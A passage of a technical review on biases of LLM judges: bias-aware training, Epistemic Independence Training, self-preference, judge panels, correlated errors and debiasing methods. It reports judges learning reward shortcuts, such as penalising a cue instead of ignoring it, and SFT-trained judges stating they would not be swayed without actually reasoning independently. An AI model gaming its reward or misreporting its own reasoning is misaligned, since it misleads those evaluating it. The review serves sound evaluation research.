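Most of the improvement in the discriminative judges also came from the data. Adding the data cut Qwen's BSR by about 19 points with the hinge loss, and switching to InfoNCE cut it by another two. The OffsetBias data, used with the hinge loss, only lowered it to 29.6%. These figures cover nine of the 12 biases, because a discriminative judge scores one answer at a time and its input never includes an answer order or a majority claim.

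On JudgeBench, training on the bias data lowered the generative judge's score by 3.7 points and that of the discriminative Qwen with InfoNCE by 4.0. The percentages fit a test of 350 pairs, so these drops amount to 13 and 14 pairs, and either could be chance. With the hinge loss, the discriminative Qwen's score rose. Varying the amount of bias data gives better evidence that it hurts general performance. On RMB, another general benchmark, the generative judge's score fell with each increase in bias data, from 61.6% with none to 53.2% with as many bias-aware pairs as ordinary ones.

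### A possible overcorrection

The trained generative judge was more accurate with the misleading feature (77.4%) than without it (72.1%). A judge that had learned to ignore the feature should be about equally accurate with and without it. Going by the published rates, adding the feature turned nearly half of this judge's wrong verdicts into right ones, compared with a third for the untrained Qwen. Both discriminative judges trained with InfoNCE and the bias data show the same pattern.

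Zhou and colleagues do not discuss this, so what follows is an inference from how they built the data. In training, the added feature always favoured the losing answer or belonged to it. A judge can therefore earn reward by treating the feature as a sign of a bad answer instead of learning to ignore it. JudgeBiasBench would not detect this, because the feature also goes with the worse answer in 10 of its 12 tests. A judge that always chose against the feature would have a BSR of zero on those tests.

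The gender and race tests could reveal whether a judge has learned to reject phrases such as "I am a woman". Such phrases appeared in bad answers in training, but in these tests they come before the better answer, so a judge that rejects them should do worse. The published results for the trained judges are averages over all the biases, so they don't show the scores on these two tests.

Easier test pairs could also explain part of the gain. The researchers kept only the rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label. A strong judge is almost certain to be right about those pairs with the feature present but may still be wrong about the original versions. The rewritten pairs may therefore be easier once a judge is no longer misled by the feature. None of the 18 untrained judges in the study was more accurate with the feature than without it, though for the strongest the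 two accuracies were close.

One run with more bias data shows why BSR is a poor guide here. With two bias-aware pairs for every four ordinary ones, the generative judge scored 76.0% without the feature and 76.2% with it, as expected of a judge that ignores the feature. Yet its BSR was 15.1%, which ranks it as worse than the judge with 10.8%. With three bias-aware pairs for every four ordinary ones, accuracy was 70.0% without the feature and 78.9% with it. The gap doesn't grow steadily with the amount of bias data, so it is probably due in part to chance. Putting the same features on the better answers in half of the test pairs would show whether the judge ignores the features or penalizes them.

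### Cues that are right half the time

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, a preprint first posted in February 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), in which a cue carries no information about which answer is right. The main model, Qwen3-4B, answered two-option exam questions. Each question came with a sentence such as "90% of people believe option B is better", and the sentence pointed to the right option half the time.

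Training used GRPO with a reward made up of several terms. The model gets 0.1 for a readable format and 1 for the right answer. If the sentence endorses the wrong option, the model gets another 0.5 for resisting it and loses 0.5 for following it. If the sentence endorses the right option, the model loses 0.3 for rejecting it and gets nothing extra for agreeing. For a response in the correct format, this gives:

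| The sentence endorses | Reward for the right option | Reward for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong option | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| The right option | 1.1 | −0.2 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under this reward is to ignore the sentence entirely, which holds for questions the model can solve. When the model has no idea of the answer, following the sentence earns 0.35 on average, guessing earns 0.525, and picking the option the sentence does not endorse earns 0.7. By these numbers, the model should accept the endorsed option only if it is more than about 61% sure of it. The threshold would be 50% with a reward for accuracy alone, so this reward slightly encourages contradicting the crowd.

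In practice, Qwen3-4B did not become contrarian about majority claims. These are its accuracies on test questions from subjects outside the training data:

| Majority claim | Before EIT | After EIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Endorses the right option | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Endorses the wrong option | 70.1% | 83.3% |

The model still did better with a helpful sentence than without one, so it had not become fully independent. But a false majority claim now lowered its accuracy by only about one point, compared with seven before.

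In a comparison run, Wang and colleagues trained only on sentences that endorsed the wrong option, which is close to how bias-aware training uses its features. They then measured how often the model kept the choice it had made without the sentence. With false claims, that share rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, slightly above the 80.0% with balanced training. With true claims, it fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, while balanced training left it almost unchanged at 89.7%. The model had learned to avoid whatever the crowd endorsed. This is the best available support for the inference about Zhou and colleagues' judges, although it comes from a different model and task.

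Balanced data was not enough to produce this result. Without the extra rewards and penalties of 0.5 and 0.3, the judge kept only 65.8% of its choices under false claims, and with the accuracy reward alone, it did no better than before training. So the terms that tilt the reward towards contradiction also seem to be what made the method work.

Wang and colleagues also tried SFT on the same questions, using written examples of independent reasoning. In 50 sampled responses from the resulting models, 89% included a statement that the model would not be swayed, but only 12% used any knowledge of the subject. After EIT, the figures were 72% and 87%. A developer who trains a judge by SFT to disregard authorship should therefore not take its written assurances as evidence that it does. The difference in results between SFT and EIT was smaller for Qwen3-4B, which reached 80.5% accuracy under false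 majority claims after SFT. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced accuracy without any cue from 84.3% to 52.1%.

### Transfer to cues that were not in the training data

EIT trained only on majority claims, so its effect on other cues tests whether resistance to one bias spreads to others. When a sentence attributed the wrong option to experts or research, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.6%. When irrelevant personal details accompanied the wrong option, it rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. Position bias did not improve. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the right option came second and stayed around 90% when it came first.

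The large gain for irrelevant details is doubtful. The untrained model's accuracies in this condition, 78.8% and 45.9%, are the same in the tables for the validation and test questions, although most other figures differ. They were probably copied from one table to the other. On the validation questions, the gain was 28 points instead of 39, which is still substantial.

The benefit of EIT transferred only partly to new kinds of question. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, false claims of authority reduced the untrained model's accuracy to 26.5%. After EIT, accuracy rose to 43.0%, still below 50%.

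EIT does not seem to have taught the model to distrust every claim of authority. When such a claim endorsed the right answer, the trained model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 89.3%, a larger gain than the untrained model's. All of these results are for multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues leave the judging of free-form answers to future work.

### Balancing authorship

The same reasoning applies if the cue is authorship. Suppose a developer trains a judge on 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, with a reward of 1 for choosing it. Because the judge is a good model, its own answer is correct in 700 pairs. The table compares three policies on this training set, on a balanced one, and on one made up only of the judge's mistakes. It assumes that judging the answers on their merits gives the right choice 65% of the time.

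| Policy | Own answer right in 70% of pairs | In 50% | In none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose own answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always choose the rival's answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Judge on merit | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the unbalanced set, the judge earns more reward by always choosing its own answer than by reading the answers, so the training rewards self-preference. A set containing only the judge's mistakes rewards blanket rejection of its own answers, which some steering vectors also produced. Judging on merit earns the most reward only in the balanced set.

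Balanced training makes the judge somewhat less accurate on close calls against weaker rivals. If the judge's own answer is right 70% of the time in use, that fact can help it decide when the text offers no clue. A judge that expressed the evidence as log-odds would be most accurate if it added $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in favour of its own answer, but balanced training discourages this. The benefit is that the judge's verdicts don't depend on a record that may not hold against the next rival.

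It also wastes data. In the example, the developer would have to drop 400 of the 700 pairs in which the judge's answer was right, or give them less weight. The problem is worse for strong models because they make fewer mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B had 20 usable failures on mathematics problems, so its balanced set would have 40 pairs.

A judge that nearly always picks its own wrong answer would also need large GRPO groups, or SFT on correct verdicts first, to produce enough correct verdicts to learn from.

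### Why authorship is harder to vary than a sentence

EIT can attach its sentence to either option without changing anything else in the question. Authorship can't be moved this way because it consists of the answer's wording, organisation and often content, which all change together when the judge's answer is replaced with someone else's.

Authorship labels are easy to change, as Chae and colleagues did by telling judges that another model's selection was their own. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) similarly tests whether invented labels for an author's age, gender or ethnicity change a judge's verdict. A developer could balance such labels just as EIT balances majority claims. But knowing the author's identity did not explain the preference that Ansari and colleagues found in medical judges, so a judge trained to ignore labels would probably still favour its own unlabelled answers.

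Style is harder to change than a label, since rewriting an answer can alter its quality and leaves its claims in place. Matching answers by how predictable they are to the judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for nine open models that checked outputs against lists of criteria. The models' own outputs were nearly always among the more predictable ones, which left too few for reliable comparisons among less predictable outputs. Within the most predictable quarter, judges were still more biased towards their own outputs than towards other models'. The ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions, where 1 would mean no difference.

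If the judge's correct answers in the training pairs are mostly to easy questions and its wrong answers mostly to hard ones, it can learn to choose its own answer when a question looks easy and the rival's when it looks hard. Including equal numbers of pairs in which the judge's answer is right and wrong would not prevent this.

A possible solution is to balance which model is correct within each question. The developer samples several answers from the judge and from the rival. If each model gets the question right only some of the time, the developer can build one pair in which only the judge's answer is correct and another in which only the rival's is. Both pairs then have the same topic and difficulty, and authorship doesn't predict which answer is right. This design still needs an answer key, and it leaves out questions the judge always gets wrong, where its mistaken beliefs are firmest.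 The developer would also have to collect new answers as training changes how the judge writes.

Yang and colleagues varied the teacher model in FairJudge's training data, which is close to varying authorship, but they did not measure the effect of that change separately.

Methods that use a language model to write flawed answers also vary authorship unintentionally. GPT-4o wrote the extra bad answers for seven of the biases in Zhou and colleagues' work and for gender and race, so answers in its style tended to lose. The judges were Qwen and Llama models, and the main risk was that they would become unfair to GPT-4o. If a developer saved money by having the judge write the flawed answers itself, the training would penalise the judge's own style, and self-preference would probably fall without the judge becoming fairer.

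### Whether any of this reduces self-preference

No published study seems to have tested whether training against other biases also reduces self-preference. Park et al., Zhou et al. and Wang et al. all tested their models on other biases, but none compared how a judge treated its own answers before and after training.

There is some reason to expect that training a judge against other biases will also reduce its self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for authoritative or emotional language may have influenced their measurements of self-preference. They also found that giving two models' answers the same style lowered the DBG score. If a judge writes long, well-formatted, assertive answers and overrates such answers from any model, bias-aware training should reduce the part of its self-preference that comes from these features.

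Other biases are unlikely to explain all of self-preference. Flattery and emotional tone can't explain much of a judge's preference for its own computer programs, and the preference on programming tasks remained when equally predictable outputs were compared. Training against attractive formatting also doesn't correct a false belief that led the judge to write a wrong answer and then approve of it. In EIT, resistance to one kind of inserted sentence carried over to other inserted material, but not to the order of the options. An unsigned answer in the judge's own style contains no inserted sentence to resist, so this resistance may not carry over to self-preference either.

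This would be easy to test. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* had already found that the untrained model preferred its own wrong answers to other models' wrong answers by 10.3 points on MMLU. Someone could repeat that measurement on the same answers after bias-aware training, and add pairs in which Qwen's own answer is the right one to check for overcorrection.

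## Panels of judges compared with retraining one judge

A developer who can't retrain a judge can instead combine the verdicts of several judges. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed this as an alternative to GPT-4, then the usual sole judge. GPT-4 was expensive, and earlier work had found that judges like it favoured their own answers.

### The first panel

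The panel's three small models were Command R from Cohere (where the researchers worked), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each judge graded without seeing the others' verdicts. On factual questions, the judges compared an answer with a reference and called it correct or incorrect. The panel then decided by what the paper calls "max voting", presumably a majority vote. On chatbot answers, the panel averaged the judges' scores from 1 to 5, because three such scores often have no majority.

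The first three columns below give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
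| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in all four columns and its own best member in three. The prompt caused part of GPT-4's poor performance. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, still below the panel's.

To measure bias, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to several models with the accuracy human graders assigned them. On questions that required several searches, the panel's deviations from the human figures had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the smallest of all. GPT-3.5's had the largest, 6.1 points. On one of the two datasets, every judge that graded its own answers was more generous to them than any other judge was. But the standard deviation reflects every kind of uneven treatment,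 so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reduced self-preference.

The whole panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The panel was seven to eight times cheaper only because its members were small models. A panel of three models priced like GPT-4 Turbo would cost three times as much as using one.

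### Averaging, voting and leaving out the author

Suppose three judges score an answer that deserves 70 out of 100. The judge that wrote it gives it 85 and the others give it 70. The mean is 75, so averaging reduces the error from 15 points to 5. In general, averaging over $K$ judges divides one judge's error by $K$.

The remaining 5 points are unfair mainly to models that aren't on the panel. If models A, B and C are all on the panel and each overrates itself by 15 points, all three gain 5 and their order doesn't change. Model D, which isn't on the panel, ends up 5 points behind an equally good model that is.

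A vote can leave more of the bias in place. Suppose one of the three judges wrote the worse answer in each pair and always votes for it, while the other two are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. The panel is then right only when both of them are, so it fails in 36% of pairs. If the third judge were neutral and also right 80% of the time, the panel would fail in about 10%.

A panel can avoid self-preference by leaving out the judge that wrote the answer, but this can cause ties and distort scores. With only two votes left, the panel in the example would tie in 32% of pairs. To see how scores can be distorted, suppose judge A marks everything 10 points lower than B and C do. Only B and C grade A's answers, so an answer worth 70 gets 70. An equally good answer by B gets 60 from A and 70 from C, for an average of 65. The strictest judge's model therefore gains a 5-point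 advantage. In pairwise comparisons, leaving out both authors prevents this distortion, but a panel then needs five members to keep three votes.

### Family preference inside a panel

Barring a model from judging its own answers doesn't remove family preference. The September 2026 audit by Awuni and colleagues did this, and answers still got an average lift of 6.7 points from their own family's judge. If a panel has one judge from each of the four families, that lift shrinks to about 1.7 points. A model from a fifth family gets no such lift, and 1.7 points is still more than most gaps between adjacent models at the top of AlpacaEval 2.0.

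The audit also found that comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers gives a wrong estimate of this bias. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi had almost none (−0.4). But Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest, and across the four families the measure followed answer quality almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.95. When Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges, the lift was 7.6 points for both families.

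A judge may also favour a model family other than its own. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a judge could overrate any model whose writing it can predict well, including one trained on the judge's answers. Picking judges with different brand names would not rule that out.

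Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that gave the families equal weight. Many of those comparisons were probably close. In 55.4% of pairs, a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted these reversals as ties, so a few consistent verdicts could decide the outcome. The panel also wasn't very accurate, matching two human annotators 57.1% of the time on a sample where they agreed. Always giving the most common label would have matched them 42.1% of the time.

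### Correlated errors

Adding judges improves a panel only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the panel's mean then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)$$

With $K_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/K_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

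$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 have about 2 effective votes ($9/4.52$). Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this above about 2.3 ($1/0.44$).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation of 0.44 comes from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. In the other three tests, judges classified how two sentences relate or chose the more plausible explanation of a short story. The correct label in these tests was the majority choice of 100 people.

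| Test | Correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three tests and practically equal to it on the fourth. On MNLI, five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, and all nine provided 2.18. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the predicted accuracy, except for one unstable method that helped on one test and hurt on another.

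Mixing judges from different families helped little. On MNLI, two judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The most highly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

Some of the correlation may come from the questions rather than the judges. Hard questions cause errors in every judge, and on ambiguous ones the judges may agree on a defensible label that most people didn't choose. Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. This adjustment would miss questions that confuse models but not people. However, the correlation was just as high on RewardBench, where the labels are less open to dispute, so ambiguity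 can't be the whole explanation.

Kohli attributes the 2024 panel's better results to Verga and colleagues comparing it with the average judge. But their results list every judge, and the panel usually beat the best one. The 2024 panel more likely succeeded because its three judges were about equally good. On SNLI, the best judge was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel, so the other judges probably outvoted it when it was right.

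Asking the same model several times is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang formed juries from repeated verdicts by one model. On the LLMBar benchmark, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. Five verdicts are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.3 at a correlation of 0.7.

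The study's main example is a poor illustration of how correlated errors limit a jury. Accuracy for the smallest Qwen3 judge rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five. Because that judge was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The comparison across all the juries is more convincing. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the observed accuracy by 8 points, while predictions that used the measured correlation missed by less than 1. Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

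### Private and shared preferences

Neither study of correlated errors measured self-preference, which a panel may reduce even when its judges' errors are highly correlated. The other judges mostly don't share one judge's preference for its own answers, so in the example with three scores, the 15 points shrink to 5 however similar the judges' other mistakes are. A panel may therefore reduce self-preference substantially and still be no more accurate than its best member.

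It can't do the same for a taste that most judges have in common. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one:

| Judge | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
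| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Averaging these five judges gives +0.53, which is worse than GPT-4o or Llama alone. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time, which equals +0.14 if they declared no ties. A model that formats its answers heavily would score well with this panel whether or not it was a member. If it were one of the judges, part of its apparent self-preference would be the preference for formatting that the judges share, and replacing it with another judge would often not remove that part.

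### UDA, a correction trained outside the judges

A panel's consensus can also help correct the individual judges. Genii does this by changing the judges' weights. *UDA* (unsupervised debiasing alignment; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judges unchanged and trains a small separate network to adjust the ratings produced by their verdicts.

Ten models answered 500 prompts and then judged one another's answers in pairs. The researchers turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which an unexpected win raises a player's rating more than an expected one. After a comparison between models $i$ and $j$, the rating of $i$ changes as follows:

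$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + \eta\,(r - \hat{p})$$

Here $r$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost, $\hat{p}$ is $i$'s probability of winning under the current ratings, and $\eta$ is a step size, normally 32. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains $32 \times (1 - 0.5) = 16$ points.

UDA's network chooses a new $\eta$ and a softer value of $r$ for every comparison. If a judge picks its own answer and the network returns 20 and 0.6, the gain is only 2 points. The inputs are embeddings of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, since a strong similarity to the judge's answer may indicate self-preference. Training pulls each judge's ratings toward the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings and uses no human labels. (The printed algorithm doesn't list the judge's verdict among the inputs. Taken literally, the corrected ratings wouldn't depend on what the judge decided,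 so the description is probably incomplete.)

The researchers tested the trained network on 100 new prompts. Before correction, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. After correction, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. UDA removed nearly all of the overrating but little of the underrating. The comparison somewhat favours UDA, because it uses the other judges' ratings as the standard, and the network was trained to produce agreement with them.

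Human labels are a better test. With UDA, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges reached 0.89 without any correction, so averaging is the better choice for a developer who can afford to run all ten. UDA makes more sense if the developer trains the network once and then runs only one judge. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only ten rated models.

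When Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's own answer from the inputs, the judges agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method. But their correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than before any correction, so judges can evidently agree more while becoming less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA may reinforce it.

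### Correcting one judge without retraining it

Activation steering and disguising an answer's author can also correct a single judge without changing its weights. Other methods change the prompt or add a second model, but of those discussed here, only structured evaluation has been tested for its effect on self-preference.

In structured evaluation, the judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decides. Yang and colleagues, who developed the test with equal-quality pairs, reasoned that a judge attracted by an answer's style would be less likely to favour that answer on every criterion. The method reduced bias by an average of 31.5%, counting only models whose bias exceeded 8 points in either direction. A reduction of that size would leave a judge with a bias of 30 points at about 20. The paper describes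 the baseline as separate scores from 0 to 10 but refers to the prompt for one-letter comparisons, so it's unclear which was used. If the baseline used separate scores, some of the improvement may come from comparing the answers side by side.

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a reasoning-based bias detector. This is a second model, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, that reads a judge's verdict and writes an analysis of whether bias influenced it. If the detector reports a bias, the judge is given the analysis and reconsiders its verdict. The researchers trained the detector on about 1,670 written analyses, which covered biases related to length, order, majority opinion and emotional tone, but not self-preference.

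The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Much of that came from a gain of 37.2 points on the length test, which was extreme: the right answer was a bare result of about two tokens, and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139. On majority claims, the gain was 9.9 points. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels learned a shortcut, and its accuracy fell to zero on a new test in which the longer answer was always right, while the detector trained on written reasoning remained accurate on that test.

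Recent judges may not need a separate detector. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models review their own verdicts for a named bias and then decide again. This improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. The detector from 2025 made the results worse in five of nine combinations with biases it wasn't trained on.

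Warning the judge before its verdict sometimes worked better than having it review the verdict afterwards. On answers with invented academic citations, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes with an ordinary prompt. A review corrected 28 of them, and a warning prevented 62. In the reviews, the judge often identified a citation as fake but still called its verdict unbiased.

None of the seven biases was self-preference. Yin and colleagues did check whether Claude was reluctant to criticise its own verdict, and found that telling it another model had made the verdict changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. This check measured a preference for its own verdicts rather than its own answers. Warnings have so far done little to reduce judges' preference for their own answers. In the preference leakage study, a warning against bias left GPT-4's Error Bias practically unchanged.

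### Access, cost and labels

Retraining a judge requires its weights, or at least a fine-tuning service from its developer, while a panel needs only the judges' verdicts. Panels and prompting are therefore often the only options for closed models such as Claude Opus 5. The choice may be between a panel of strong, uncorrected judges and a much smaller retrained judge. Nearly all the retraining evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the panel may well judge better even if the small judge is less biased.

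Retraining takes more computation at the start than using a panel, but less per verdict. Suppose retraining takes 10 GPU hours and each verdict by a judge of the same size takes 2 GPU seconds. A panel of three such judges needs 4 extra GPU seconds per verdict, so the retrained judge uses less computation in total after 9,000 verdicts. This leaves out the training labels, which can cost more than the computation. Some prompt corrections are cheaper than either method. Soumik tested a prompt that asked for criteria and reasoning, run with the answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement with human labels at about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015, though these figures measure accuracy rather than self-preference.

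A panel can produce a verdict without reference labels, but a developer needs them to check whether the panel is better than its best member, which Kohli's results put in doubt. Retraining needs labels from the start, and these often come from a panel anyway. In *Breaking the Mirror*, the labels were the majority vote of three gold judges, so the judge trained on them could learn any mistake the three had in common.

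The main advantage of retraining against shared biases is that it can use labels from another source, such as an answer key or human votes. If every available judge overrates formatted answers, no way of combining their verdicts will reveal the bias. Training pairs in which formatting doesn't predict the better answer could teach one judge to ignore formatting. Retraining several judges on the same data may also make a panel of them less useful, because their errors become more alike. If the correlation among three judges' errors rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the panel's effective votes would fall from 1.67 to 1.36.

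### Updates and use as a reward

Changing the judge can alter a benchmark's results even when the answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang tested 18 upgrades from one judge to the next larger or newer version. Only two improved accuracy by a statistically reliable amount, both from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter one. On one dataset, the 32-billion-parameter judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

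Replacing one member of a panel has a limited effect on its scores. If a new member of a panel of three scores answers 6 points higher than the old one did, the mean rises by 2. A developer who retrains a single judge can keep it frozen for years, which users of commercial models can't count on. But a low-rank adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so moving to a newer base model means training again. It also means repeating the tests for self-preference, because the new model writes differently.

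Using a panel to provide rewards for training another model takes a lot of compute. GRPO with 64 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts produces 640,000 outputs, so three judges would have to give 1.92 million verdicts.

The model in training can also learn to write in styles that the judges overrate. If one of three judges adds 15 points for its own style, imitating that style raises the average reward by 5 points. Under a majority vote, imitating it gains nothing as long as the other two judges agree. If all three overrate the same style, neither method reduces the advantage. A retrained judge's correction may stop working as the model's writing changes, because the judge learned from answers written before the new training began. The panel studies discussed here tested panels only for evaluation, so how well a panel works as a reward remains an open question.

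### The lack of a direct comparison

None of the studies discussed here tests both a panel and a judge retrained against self-preference on the same answers. The Genii study came closest, taking a majority vote over ten verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B without further training. All ten came from the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how a panel of different models would perform.

Yang, Bao and colleagues compared their detector with two judges that other developers had fine-tuned. Llama 3.1 70B with the detector did better than both on all four biases. On the length test, it scored 94.0%, compared with 59.2% for the better fine-tuned judge. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on examples of these same biases. The comparison also did not include a panel or test for self-preference.

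The answers from the Genii study would be enough for a first direct test. A panel could vote on the same pairs that the trained Qwen judged. Llama and Gemma shouldn't be on it, because they wrote the right answers and could choose them out of self-preference. The panel would need at least three judges from other families.
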